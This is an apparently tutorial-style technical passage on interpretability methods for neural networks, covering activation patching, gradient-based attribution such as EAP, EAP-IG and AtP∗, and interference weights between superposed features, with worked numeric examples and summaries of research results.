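Whether an always-on unit should rank high depends on the purpose of the ranking. An engineer pruning the network should keep the edge from B to T, or raise T's bias to compensate. A researcher asking why the model answers "Germany" instead of "America" can usually treat such an edge as background, but a full account of how the model produces a country name at all would have to include it. Replacing signals with zero, or with an average over more varied inputs, can reveal parts that comparing two similar prompts misses, such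 as those that carried a variable's name in Gao and colleagues' models.

### In defence of the score

Patching results depend on the contrast as well as the network. Suppose we choose a different corrupted prompt, for which A is 1, B is 2 and C is 1. Patching the edge from A to T now has no effect, while patching the edge from B to T changes the output by 2. B goes from almost irrelevant to most important, although the clean run and the weights are unchanged. The score doesn't depend on a second prompt.

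This is a practical problem because even simple prompts allow many contrasts. Heimersheim and Nanda list several for the prompt "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to". Swapping the first two names changes the position of the answer but not the answer. Changing the second "John" to "Alice" leaves no repeated name, which tests how the model recognises this kind of sentence. They recommend small changes for exploring what each component does and a broad range of changes for confirming that a circuit is complete.

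A more serious objection is that patching can put the model into a state that no real input produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with a circle. Suppose two activations, P and Q, always lie within a circle of radius 1, so that P² + Q² is never more than 1. In one run P is 1 and Q is 0, and in the other P is 0 and Q is 1. If we copy only Q from the second run into the first, both are 1. Each value is normal on its own, but together they give a point about 1.41 from the centre, outside the circle.

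A later unit could respond to this impossible combination. On real inputs, P + Q is never more than about 1.41, so a unit that computes ReLU(P + Q − 1.5) always outputs 0. In the patched run, it outputs 0.5. If this unit affects the model's output, the measured effect of Q will include a contribution through a path that is never active on real inputs.

Grant and colleagues construct a small network in which patching produces a false confirmation. They take an input from class B and add the average difference between the two classes to the network's internal state. The network then classifies the input as A, as the researcher would expect. But for one type of input, this happens only because the patch activates a unit that is inactive on every natural input from either class. When they move the patched state back into the normal range for class A, the unit turns off and the network no longer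 classifies the input as A.

Grant and colleagues also tested three common kinds of intervention on real models, and all three produced states outside the models' normal distribution. This doesn't prove that the experiments' conclusions are wrong, because such states are harmless for many purposes if the later layers don't respond to the difference. However, a patch that seems harmless in one context can change the output in another, so they recommend testing interventions in several contexts and reporting how far they take the model from its normal states. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) cites work showing that patching estimates also include interaction effects, which grow as the patched activations move further from the clean ones.

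The score avoids this problem as long as we use it only to describe what each edge contributed in a normal run. If we use it to predict what would happen without the edge, we are imagining a network in which the signal is zero, which may be even less realistic than a patched network. In the original pair of runs, patching changes B's activation from 6 to 5.8, while setting it to zero moves it 30 times as far.

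## Gradient-based approximations to patching

Gradient-based methods take more computation than the weight-times-activation score but less than exact patching. Unlike the score, they account for how much the source changes between the runs and how strongly the metric responds to the target. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to compute both quantities for every edge in the network.

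### Three factors for one weight

Patching an edge changes its target's pre-activation by w_ij × (a_i′ − a_i), where a_i′ is the source's corrupted activation. If this change is small, the metric M changes by roughly the same amount multiplied by its slope:

effect ≈ w_ij × (a_i′ − a_i) × ∂M/∂z_j

The third factor is the gradient at the target, the rate at which the metric changes with the target's pre-activation z_j when everything downstream responds. The first two factors are exact, so any error comes from the gradient, which treats the rest of the network as linear.

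In the earlier example with targets T and U, the gradient is 1 at T and 0.01 at U.

| Edge | Weight | Change in source | Gradient at target | Estimated effect | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to T | 2 | −1 | 1 | −2 | 2 |
| B to T | 0.5 | −0.2 | 1 | −0.1 | 3 |
| C to T | −1.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| B to U | 2 | −0.2 | 0.01 | −0.004 | 12 |

The estimates equal the patching results exactly, because both ReLU units stay active in every test.

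If we replace a_i′ with zero and the gradient with 1, the formula becomes −w_ij × a_i, whose size is the weight-times-activation score. The score is therefore a gradient estimate that uses a zero baseline and assumes the metric responds equally to every target. That assumption doesn't affect comparisons between edges into the same target on one input, since those edges share a gradient. But it is why the edge from B to U ranks first.

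We can also keep the gradient and use a zero baseline. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026), a paper on editing what language models know, writes the method as activation times gradient. For the edge from B to U, this gives 2 × 6 × 0.01 = 0.12, which is the true effect of setting the edge to zero.

### Edge attribution patching

Neel Nanda proposed the gradient estimate, under the name attribution patching, as a fast substitute for activation patching. Syed and colleagues applied it to every edge of a transformer and called the result edge attribution patching (EAP). For each pair of prompts:

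1. Run the corrupted prompt and save the output of every component.
2. Run the clean prompt, save the same outputs and compute the metric.
3. Run one backward pass from the metric and save the gradient at every component's input.
4. For each edge, subtract the source's clean output from its corrupted output, and take the dot product of the result with the gradient at the target's input.

They average the scores over many pairs, rank the edges by absolute value and keep the top k as the circuit.

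Step 4 has no separate weight term because the vectors already include the weights. The source's output includes its output weights, and the gradient at the target's input includes the target's input weights. For two features, the dot product equals the virtual weight times the change in the source's activation times the gradient at the target's pre-activation.

The number of passes EAP needs per pair of prompts doesn't depend on the number of edges. For 100 pairs, EAP takes 200 forward passes and 100 backward passes, whereas exact patching would take millions of passes even in GPT-2 small. This difference matters even more for small components in large models. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neurons to test in the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla on a single 1,024-token prompt, treating each neuron at each position separately.

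In 2023, Syed and colleagues compared EAP with ACDC, the greedy search that patches edges one at a time. They used three tasks for which researchers had already found circuits by hand, and measured how well each method separated the edges in those circuits from the rest. EAP did best on two tasks, and ACDC with KL divergence did best on the third.

This was a surprise, since EAP only approximates the measurement that ACDC makes. Syed and colleagues found that high accuracy didn't explain it. In a small model that completes Python documentation, EAP's estimates accounted for only 27% of the variance in the exact patching effects. The line of best fit had a slope of 0.53, which they took to mean that EAP overestimates effects about twofold. That slope is poor evidence of a general overestimate, because a weak correlation also flattens the line. Two sets of scores with the same spread and an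 R² of 0.27 would give a slope of 0.52. They had better evidence of overestimation for a few outlying edges. When they moved the signal gradually from its clean to its corrupted value, the metric changed quickly at first and then levelled off, so the initial slope predicted too large an effect.

EAP's success in this comparison shows that a rough estimate can still sort edges usefully, at least when judged against a circuit found by hand. Running ACDC on the edges EAP kept worked better than EAP alone.

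EAP also fails completely with some metrics. KL divergence from the clean run reaches its minimum of zero in the clean run itself, so its slope there is zero and every edge scores zero. Optimal Brain Damage uses curvature instead of slope for the same reason.

### When the target has stopped responding

The slope can also be zero at a single target. Suppose a network's output is min(z, 1), which is flat once z exceeds 1. One edge with weight 1 supplies all of z, and its source has activation 3 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. Patching the edge lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the true effect has size 1. The slope at z = 3 is zero, so the gradient estimate is 3 × 0 = 0, while the weight-times-activation score is 1 × 3 = 3.

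The score is three times too large, but it keeps the edge on the list, while the gradient estimate removes it. The cruder method can therefore catch an edge that the better one misses, but not because it detects saturation. If the source's corrupted activation were 2, patching would leave the output at 1. The gradient estimate of zero would then be correct, and the score would still be 3.

Starting from the corrupted run also gives a wrong estimate. The slope at z = 0 is 1, so the estimated effect of restoring the clean signal is 3, but the true effect is again 1.

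Integrated gradients, a method first developed to score a network's inputs, averages the slope over the whole path between the two values. As z falls from 3 to 0, the slope is 0 for the first two-thirds of the path and 1 for the last third. The average slope of 1/3 times the change of 3 gives the true effect, 1. In practice we can only sample the path. With five evenly spaced points (3, 2.4, 1.8, 1.2 and 0.6), only the last has a slope of 1, so the estimate is 0.6, compared with 0.9 for ten points.

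### Averaging the slope over blended prompts

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) combines this idea with EAP to get EAP-IG. The method blends the token embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts in several proportions, runs the model on each blend, and averages the gradients at each target. An edge's score is the change in its source's output multiplied by this average. The paper uses five blends, so the method takes about five times as long as EAP. EAP-IG also works with KL divergence, because the gradient isn't zero once the input moves away from the clean prompt.

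Hanna and colleagues judged circuits by faithfulness instead of overlap with circuits from earlier work. They kept the clean signals on a circuit's edges, put corrupted signals on all the others, and measured how much of the behaviour remained. On six tasks in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's. Circuits chosen by exact patching were sometimes more faithful than both.

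Blending fixes the saturation problem, but it also makes EAP-IG estimate a slightly different quantity from patching. Patching changes one edge and holds the other inputs to that edge's target at their clean values, whereas all the components change together from one blend to the next. EAP-IG's score can therefore include interactions between components that patching a single edge would not produce.

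### Saturated attention and effects that cancel

Kramár and colleagues use attribution patching to rank components, then patch the highest-ranked ones exactly. Exact patching removes components that were ranked too high, but it can't recover important ones ranked near the bottom. They therefore looked for the causes of such misses, found two, and corrected for them in a method called AtP∗.

The first cause is saturation inside attention heads. When a head puts nearly all its attention on one position, a small change in the query barely affects the attention weights, although a patch might move the attention elsewhere. AtP∗ recalculates the attention weights exactly for each patched query or key, and uses the gradient only for the computation after that. Doing this for every query and key takes less computation than two forward passes. In Pythia-12B, this correction accounted for most of the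 improvement on the attention components plotted in the paper.

The second cause is cancellation. Suppose a component raises the metric by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through later layers, for a total effect of 1. If the gradient overestimates the indirect part by 10%, the estimate becomes 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, a tenth of the true effect. AtP∗ runs an extra backward pass for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. When the blocked layer carries the indirect effect, the estimate is 10, so the component no longer looks unimportant.

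The evidence for this explanation is mixed. Kramár and colleagues highlight three components that the second repair recovered. In two, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, as expected from cancellation. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect routes.

### Replacing the slope with a ratio

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) keeps the change between the two runs but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, the method that traces an image classifier's output back to its pixels. At a smooth activation function, the coefficient is the output divided by the input instead of the local slope. At the saturated unit above, this ratio is 1/3, and multiplying it by the change of 3 gives the correct effect of 1 from a single backward pass. The estimate is correct here because the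 corrupted value is zero. If z fell only from 3 to 2, the estimate would be 1/3, although the true effect would be zero.

Like attribution graphs, RelP also treats attention weights and normalisation denominators as constants. It does this to stop these layers from creating or destroying relevance as it propagates backward. But RelP then can't score signals that act by changing where a head attends, which AtP∗ captures by recalculating the attention weights.

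Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested RelP on 100 pairs of prompts for the "Mary" task in eight models. They correlated its estimates with the results of exact patching for attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, RelP had a correlation of 0.956, while attribution patching had a correlation of 0.006, too low for its estimates to be useful. RelP improved on attribution patching most for MLP outputs and the residual stream, and it required the same amount of compute.

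*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared EAP-IG and RelP on six tasks in models with up to 4 billion parameters and found that they agreed only weakly. The average rank correlation between their scores for attention heads and MLP layers on the same example was 0.36. The circuits they produced for the same task shared 23% of their combined components, whereas EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks shared 56%. The two methods can't both have been close to exact patching, because then they would have agreed with each other. The paper didn't check the scores against exact patching, so we can't tell which method was closer.

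### Correcting for curvature

Users of a gradient estimate would like to know when to distrust it. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, approach this by adding the next term of the approximation:

effect ≈ g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

Here δ is the change in a component's activation, g is the gradient, and g·δ is the usual estimate. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the metric with respect to the component's activation, including the effects of all later layers. For example, suppose the metric is z² and patching raises z from 1 to 1.5. The slope at z = 1 is 2, so the first term is 2 × 0.5 = 1. The second derivative is also 2, so the second term is ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 0.25. The two terms add up to 1.25, which is the exact effect of patching.

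The formula needs only the product Hδ, which a second backward pass gives without computing H itself. The whole procedure takes about three times as long as attribution patching. If the second term is about as large in magnitude as the first, curvature could change the estimate's size or even its sign. In the example, the ratio of the second term's magnitude to the first's is 0.25.

A single correction is not enough when the patch is large or the target is saturated. At z = 3, the function min(z, 1) has zero slope and zero curvature, so the second term adds nothing. Zhang and Wang therefore divide the patch into K equal steps and recalculate both terms at each step. In theory, for smooth functions, the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/K². With five steps, the estimate for the saturated unit is 0.6, the same as integrated gradients gives with five points.

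The method was tested mostly on attention heads, in models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. The tasks were the "Mary" task, choosing a later year, and completing factual statements. The table gives the average error for the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps | Integrated gradients, ten points |
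|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, "Mary" | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 | 3.30 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, "Mary" | 14.80 | 5.69 | 2.94 | 3.16 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, "Mary" | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 | too slow |
| Pythia-410M, "Mary" | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 | 17.26 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.71 | 43.16 | 40.66 | 40.57 |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.82 | 56.97 | 56.93 | too slow |

The version of integrated gradients in the table moves one head at a time, unlike EAP-IG. This version would take about 25 GPU-days per task on Llama-3.1-8B, while a single curvature correction takes 2.4 to 28.7 GPU-hours on the larger models.

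The five-step method removes most of the error on the "Mary" task in three of the four models. In Pythia-410M, a single correction more than doubles the error because the patches are too large for it. On factual statements, no method gets the error below 40% in either Gemma model. More steps may not help much. Integrated gradients should approach the exact effect as the number of points grows, but its error on the Pythia task was 17.26% with 10 points and 18.47% with 35, so something other than the number of steps must account for most of that error.

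Attribution patching can underestimate a head so much that a small circuit could omit it. In GPT-2, a layer 4 head that detects repeated names has a true effect of 0.765, the seventh largest in the model. Attribution patching estimated its effect at 0.174 and ranked it 27th. One correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. The warning value was 1.32, above the recommended threshold of 0.3.

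The warning produces many false alarms. In a test on Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of the components. The flagged components included 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that inaccurate. False alarms waste some computation but don't make the results worse. In GPT-2, correcting only the components above a threshold of 0.1 gave 97% of the benefit of correcting them all, with 28% of the computation.

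### Where the error comes from

Zhang and Wang conclude that most of the error comes from the response of later layers, not from the patched component's own nonlinearity. The network's full curvature was 2 to 66 times as large as the curvature of a neuron's activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. A correction based only on the neuron's own curvature gave errors above 750%. But the local formula they describe also leaves out how strongly the metric responds to the neuron, so it would probably fail even if the neuron's own nonlinearity were the main problem.

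Another of their results suggests that, for neurons, it often is. In Pythia-410M, the median error was 35% when they estimated the effect from a neuron's pre-activation and 4% when they used its activation. Exact patching gives the same effect in both cases, because setting the pre-activation determines the activation. The two samples of neurons were not the same size, but only the activation function separates the two estimates, so it probably causes most of the larger error.

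This matters for scoring edges because the three-factor formula takes the gradient at the target's pre-activation. We could avoid much of the error in the way AtP∗ does for attention, by recalculating the target's activation exactly and using the gradient only after it:

effect ≈ [f(z_j + w_ij × (a_i′ − a_i)) − f(z_j)] × ∂M/∂a_j

where f is the target's activation function and a_j is its activation. For the saturated unit, the bracket is 0 − 1 and the gradient is 1, so the size of the effect is correct. The extra cost is one evaluation of f per edge.

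Attribution patching may be accurate enough for features in some settings without correction. Zhang and Wang tested about 2,500 dictionary features in each of two layers of GPT-2 on the "Mary" task. The uncorrected estimates correlated with exact patching at 0.9996 or higher. The correction still reduced the average error by more than 80%, but it can hardly have changed the features' ranking. The features came from the residual stream of one small model, so the result may not hold for other models.

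We can measure some of the errors directly instead of calculating curvature. In a follow-up with Minxing Zheng, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026), Zhang and Wang patch a few components exactly and use the errors to correct the estimates for the rest. This works because a few components account for most of the error, and the estimate for each component tends to be wrong in the same way on different prompts of the same task.

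### Gradients without a corrupted prompt

All these repairs still need a corrupted prompt, and the choice of prompt can change the circuit. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, propose a method called Spectral Circuit Analysis that compares paraphrases instead:

1. Take 100 examples of a task and write five paraphrases of each. Compute the gradient of the task's loss with respect to the model's weights, and average it over the paraphrases.
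2. Collect the gradients for each layer's attention heads, and separately for its MLP matrices. Use singular value decomposition, which finds the main directions in a set of vectors, and keep the directions that account for 95% of the total squared size.
3. Score each head or matrix by its share of these directions, adjusted for its number of parameters. Multiply this by a measure of how consistently that layer's gradients point the same way across examples.

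The gradient with respect to a weight is the source's activation times the gradient at the target, summed over token positions. The method therefore uses two quantities from the three-factor formula, but not the weight or any difference between runs. Whatever the gradients share across examples should reflect the task, while the wording of individual prompts should contribute mostly noise.

Zhang and colleagues applied the method to 12 tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. To test a ranking, they replaced the activations of the top-ranked attention heads with corrupted ones and measured how quickly the behaviour disappeared. On the six GPT-2 tasks they present in most detail, the method did about as well as EAP and two versions of EAP-IG, or better. On four of these, it beat all three when they patched ten or fewer heads. For the "Mary" task, the method's top ten heads all belonged to the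 26-head circuit that Wang and colleagues had found with path patching. Rankings based on the size of the same gradients, or on how consistently they pointed in one direction, did much worse, so the method's performance seems to come from the decomposition.

The method still requires choosing which competing answers to contrast, because the loss is the difference between their logits or probabilities. It also ranks whole heads and MLP matrices, so it can't identify which edges between them produce the behaviour.

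## Large weights between features that do no useful work

Patching and its gradient estimates measure connections on chosen prompts. A more ambitious goal is to describe the model on every prompt by reading the virtual weights between features directly. The main obstacle is that some large virtual weights serve no purpose and exist only because the features share a narrow residual stream. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* defines an interference weight as a virtual weight between interpretable components that is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

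Large weights that do no useful work also affect the weight-times-activation score, because the score uses each weight unchanged. A useless weight drops out of the ranking when its source feature is inactive, since the score is then zero, but it stays in when the source is active.

### Why unrelated features are connected

The virtual weight between two features is zero only if the source's decoder vector is perpendicular to the target's encoder vector. When there are more features than dimensions, some pairs that should be unconnected will have nonzero weights.

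Suppose n sources each need to excite one target of their own with weight 1, and every other weight should be zero. If the signals pass through d dimensions, the full table of virtual weights has rank at most d (it has at most d independent rows). The squares of all its entries must then add up to at least n²/d. The n useful weights account for n of this, which leaves

total of the squared unwanted weights ≥ n²/d − n

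For 100 features and 20 dimensions, the squares of the unwanted weights sum to at least 500 − 100 = 400, spread over 9,900 pairs. The average square is about 0.04, so a typical unwanted weight is about 0.2, a fifth as large as a useful one. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) describes this as weight superposition, because if the features are in superposition, the weights between them must be too.

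Training can't remove the unwanted weights, but it can put the large ones where they do little damage. Suppose a feature for French recipes has an activation of 2 and a virtual weight of 0.4 to a feature for C++ code. The French recipe feature then adds 0.8 to the C++ feature's pre-activation. If the C++ feature needs a pre-activation of 1 to turn on, it stays off and nothing later in the model changes. The weight doesn't affect the loss, so training doesn't tend to shrink it.

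*Circuit Tracing* found signs of this in its 18-layer model. The researchers examined the connections between 1,000 features that appear in graphs for addition problems, using a sample of about 150 million tokens. Even among the largest one in a million weights, a significant proportion of the positive ones joined features that were never active together in that sample. They call this suggestive, since a larger sample might have included tokens where both features were active.

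For a feature that prompts the model to name a game, many of the largest virtual weights connected it to features with no clear relation to games, which made the weights harder to interpret.

One remedy is to study a narrow domain. Among features active on addition problems, most connections made sense. For instance, features for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" excited features for outputting a number that ends in 5. But narrowing the domain doesn't help describe the whole model.

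### Averaging over data

The more general remedy is to multiply each virtual weight by a statistic that measures how often and how strongly the connection is in use. For a source i and a target j with virtual weight V_ij, the expected residual attribution (ERA) is

ERA_ij = V_ij × average of (a_i × [a_j > 0])

The bracket is 1 if the target is active and 0 otherwise, so ERA is the average signed weight-times-activation score over a large body of text, counting only tokens on which the target is active. It covers only the direct path along the residual stream, not paths through attention heads.

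Weak activations of a feature often don't match its usual meaning. The target-weighted version (TWERA) therefore gives more weight to tokens on which the target is strongly active:

TWERA_ij = V_ij × (average of a_i × a_j) / (average of a_j)

In an invented example with 100 tokens, the target is a feature for naming a game. Its activation is 4 on five tokens, 1 on another five, and 0 on the remaining 90, for an average of 0.25.

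| Source | Virtual weight | Source's activation | ERA | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board games | 0.5 | 2 when the target is at 4 | 0.05 | 0.8 |
| Competition | 0.5 | 2 when the target is at 1 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| Always on | 0.02 | 30 on every token | 0.06 | 0.6 |
| Tax forms | 0.8 | 1 on some tokens where the target is off | 0 | 0 |
| Game already named | −3 | 2 on some tokens where the target is off | 0 | 0 |

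For the board-games feature, the ERA average is 5 × 2 / 100 = 0.1, and multiplying it by 0.5 gives 0.05. For TWERA, the average product is 5 × 2 × 4 / 100 = 0.4. Dividing it by 0.25 and multiplying by 0.5 gives 0.8.

Both measures remove the tax-forms feature, which has the largest positive weight but is never active at the same time as the target. TWERA also separates the board games and competition features, which ERA ranks equally. In *Circuit Tracing*, reordering the connections of the real game-naming feature by TWERA filtered out many unrelated concepts and kept sensible ones, such as a feature for ultimate frisbee.

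The third row of the table shows a known fault. The always-on source has a tiny weight, but it ranks first by ERA and second by TWERA. The researchers saw the same pattern in their model, where many extremely small virtual weights had large TWERA values. TWERA therefore removes interference but also changes which of the remaining connections look important. Golimblevskaia and colleagues conclude that the method is sensitive to the choice of dataset.

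A small weight isn't always a sign of error, though. The always-on source adds 0.6 to the target each time, and its weight is tiny only because of the source's scale, which we could change without changing what the model does. The better objection is that an always-on source can't explain why the target turns on for some tokens and not others.

The last row shows the second fault. The feature for "game already named" may be what keeps the target off, but it scores zero, just like the unrelated tax-forms feature. A perfect inhibitor is never active together with its target, so any measure that depends on co-activation will miss it.

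### A toy model with a known answer

To judge such measures, we need to know which weights are useful, so Olah, Turner and Conerly trained small networks to imitate a known circuit. In the simplest case, the network has to copy 100 features to its output through 20 dimensions. They trained two such networks from different random starts. The useful weights were clearly positive in both, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other.

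In this model, the useful weights are also larger than the rest, so a threshold on size would separate them. Size is a less reliable guide in real models. An earlier study of a one-layer language model found a feature for base64 text (data encoded as letters and digits) whose sensible and senseless weights to output tokens overlapped in size. Such overlap is also a problem for Golimblevskaia and colleagues' method, which considers only unusually large weights and so misses useful weights of ordinary size.

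A second toy network reproduced the overlap. It had to compute

y = ReLU(Ax + v)

for 128 features passing through 16 dimensions. The matrix A has 16,384 entries, of which only about 200 are nonzero, and v is a constant of −0.1.

The note gives two definitions of an interference weight. The first is the difference between a weight's actual value and its ideal value. Under the second, a weight is useful if removing it raises the loss, and interference otherwise. Neither definition is practical for a large model. A transcoder with 10 million features has tens of trillions of feature pairs, and the second definition requires a separate test for each.

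Olah and colleagues therefore compared four measures that take less computation: the weight alone, ERA, TWERA, and how often the two features are active together. They counted a weight as useful if removing it raised the loss by more than 0.0001. The measures looked more promising when judged by how much of the total benefit they recovered than by how many useful weights they found, because some useful weights matter much more than others. They asked readers to treat these results with low confidence.

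Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, later rebuilt the second network but froze the matrix that compresses the features, and they added two methods to the comparison. Expected Gradients is a form of integrated gradients that picks its sample points at random. Their own method trains a ranking of the weights so that the network performs well when it keeps only the top k, for many values of k. Both did far better than all four original measures, and nearly matched a perfect ranking when weights were judged by the effect of removing them one at a time. Arora and colleagues also question that standard, because the effect of removing several weights together may differ from the sum of their separate effects.

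### Expanding a one-layer language model

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026), Nicholas Turner, Jeffrey Wu and Joshua Batson looked for interference weights in a one-layer transformer they had trained on English text and code. The model has a 256-dimensional residual stream, four attention heads, 1,024 MLP neurons, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and 2.9 million parameters in total.

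They replaced the MLP layer with a transcoder of 4,096 features and calculated every virtual weight in the model. Inputs are either tokens or positions, since the model has a separate vector for each of 1,024 positions in the text. The model has no normalisation, so every virtual weight is a fixed product of matrices. There are six families:

| From | To | Virtual weights |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens and positions | Logits | 21.0 million |
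| Tokens and positions | Features | 21.0 million |
| Features | Logits | 16.8 million |
| Tokens and positions, through attention | Logits | 83.9 million |
| Tokens and positions, through attention | Features | 83.9 million |
| Pairs of tokens and positions | Attention scores | 104.9 million |

The total is about 331 million, more than 100 times the number of parameters in the original model. The expanded model makes the same predictions as the original if a correction is added for the transcoder's errors. But its weights can't vary independently, because they are all products of a much smaller set of numbers, the parameters of the original model and the transcoder.

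In a one-layer model, we know the meanings of tokens and logits in advance, so if a weight between a token and a logit makes no sense, we can't blame a badly chosen feature.

### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues measured two properties of a virtual weight. Effectiveness is how much the weight changes the model's output probabilities, and helpfulness is whether that change improves the predictions.

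Effectiveness estimates the KL divergence between the outputs with and without the weight:

effectiveness = ½ × average of Var_p(a)

Here a lists the amount that the weight adds to each logit, and Var_p is the variance of these amounts, with each token counted in proportion to its probability. If a weight adds the same amount to every logit, the probabilities don't change, and the variance is correctly zero. The researchers averaged over about 537 million tokens.

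For a weight w that leads straight to the logit of token j, the formula becomes

effectiveness = ½ × average of (w × s)² × p_j × (1 − p_j)

where s is the source's activation and p_j is the probability of token j. This is the square of the weight-times-activation score, multiplied by a factor for how much the token's probability can move. Optimal Brain Damage has the same form, and Turner and colleagues describe their measure as its direct descendant.

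The extra factor can easily outweigh the score. Suppose a source has an activation of 1. A weight of 3 to a token with probability 0.00001 has an effectiveness of about 0.000045, while a weight of 1 to a token with probability 0.2 has an effectiveness of 0.08. The first weight has three times the score but less than a thousandth of the effectiveness.

If the target is a feature, the researchers recalculate its activation without the weight:

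change in activation = f(z) − f(z − w × s)

where z is the target's pre-activation and f sets any value below the feature's threshold to zero. They then multiply the square of this change by the variance of the feature's own effects on the logits. This repairs ERA's problem with inhibition. If a source contributes −2 and the target's pre-activation is −0.5, the target is off and ERA counts nothing. Without the source, the pre-activation would be 1.5. If this is above the threshold, the change has a size of 1.5.

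Helpfulness is the average change in loss when a weight is removed, the same measure as in the toy model. For a weight that leads to the logit of token j, the change on one token of text is

change in loss = log(1 − p_j × (1 − e^(−w × s))) + (w × s if j is the correct next token)

For example, suppose w × s is 2 and p_j is 0.1. Removing the weight lowers the loss by 0.09 if j is the wrong token and raises it by 1.91 if j is correct. The weight therefore helps overall if j is correct more than about 4.5% of the time. Most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others, so a lot of text is needed to establish the sign of the average effect.

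### Individual weights

The clearest interference weight in the model starts at the token "IN". When the text contains "ACETYLCHOLIN", the model correctly predicts a final "E". But the largest logit weight from "IN" is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training set. Whenever this weight changes the output, it makes the prediction worse.

It rarely changes the output by much, because other paths lower the same logit. Its effectiveness is around a thousandth that of the most effective weights from "IN". Sorting by effectiveness removes "utions" from the top of the list and puts "T" first and "E" second. The other leading tokens are also plausible upper-case continuations.

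Large weights aren't always misleading. One transcoder feature responds to Chinese text, and its largest positive weights point to the Chinese full stop and to bytes that begin Chinese characters. Its strongest negative weights suppress tokens such as " European" and " fran". The large positive weights are helpful, and sorting by effectiveness instead of weight hardly changes the list.

A feature for the ends of words in French and other European languages is an intermediate case. Its largest weights point to Arabic-script tokens. Sorting by effectiveness moves these weights down the ranking, but harmful weights remain scattered among the helpful ones even at high effectiveness.

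One feature activates on line breaks in computer code, mostly in repeated declarations. Its largest positive inputs come from positions, which suggests it responds to places in the text. The weight from the line-break token is small, and the strongest negative weights come from other kinds of white space.

Each position affects the feature both directly and through attention. Turner and colleagues measured both effects in 271 passages and found that they almost cancel. When one rises by 1, the other falls by 0.993 on average, and the combined input never exceeds about 30% of what the feature needs to activate. The position weights are large and in constant use, but they explain almost nothing about when the feature turns on.

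The feature actually depends on both attention and inhibition. Attention detects that the text is code, about equally at line breaks and at other white space. The negative direct weights then inhibit the feature at the other white space, so it is active only at line breaks. Sorting by effectiveness or helpfulness puts these weights at the top. The ranking may also reflect frequency, because each position occurs only once in 1,024 tokens, while line breaks and spaces are common in code.

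### How many weights the model can lose

If interference weights are mostly ineffective, removing the least effective weights should do little harm. Turner and colleagues tested this on text they had not used for scoring:

| Weights removed | Increase in loss (nats per token) |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 0.01 |
| 85% | 0.07 |

For comparison, the intact model's loss is 4.94 nats lower than that from guessing every token with equal probability. Removing the smallest virtual weights instead did much more damage at every level, for every family of weights except negative weights from features to logits. Keeping only 1% of the weights, about as many as the original model has parameters, hurt performance badly.

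They also measured the helpfulness of 1,111 weights chosen to cover the full range of effectiveness. The least effective had almost no effect on the loss. In the middle of the range, some weights were helpful and others harmful. The most effective weights were all helpful, and in each family the top helpful weight was at least 10 times as effective as any harmful one. This makes sense, because training puts strong pressure on a weight that does serious damage and very little on one that hardly affects the output.

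The result was less encouraging in a separate random sample of 7,765 weights, where 47.6% had positive average helpfulness. Noise would make about half of the useless weights look positive, but tens of percent were still helpful when the researchers counted only weights whose confidence interval excluded zero. That leaves tens of millions of weights to interpret in a one-layer model.

Many of these weights help only slightly, and the researchers estimate that keeping 2.43% of all the weights would preserve 90% of the total helpfulness. The missing tenth still matters. If we scale the sample up to the whole model, positive helpfulness totals about 6 nats, so losing a tenth would raise the loss by about 0.6 nats. Preserving 99% would require 13.6% of the weights and raise the loss by about 0.06 nats, close to the measured increase when only the most effective 15% are kept. This calculation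 assumes that the effects of removing weights simply add together, and it ignores any gain from removing harmful ones.

### What multiplying by activation filters out

The weight-times-activation score is zero whenever the source is off, but not when the source is on and the target is off, as with the French recipes and the C++ code. Attribution graphs remove such edges by including only active features, and ERA removes them with its bracket. Both methods therefore drop all pairs that are never active together, including the edge from any inhibitor that keeps its target completely off.

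Neither step helps with "IN" and "utions". A token is either present or absent, so its activation is always 1 when it appears. Every edge from "IN" to a logit therefore has a score equal to the size of its virtual weight, and "utions" still ranks first. An attribution graph would probably leave this edge out, but only because graphs include just the most likely logits. The low probability of "utions" shows that the edge is unimportant.

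Multiplying by activation doesn't filter out the position inputs to the line-break feature either, because each input is large and its source is active at the same time as the target. The two inputs cancel, but this shows only when their signed contributions are added.

Harmful weights are even harder to identify, because a score based on weight and activation contains no information about whether the prediction was correct. Effectiveness has the same limitation, so it couldn't separate the French feature's harmful weights from its helpful ones.

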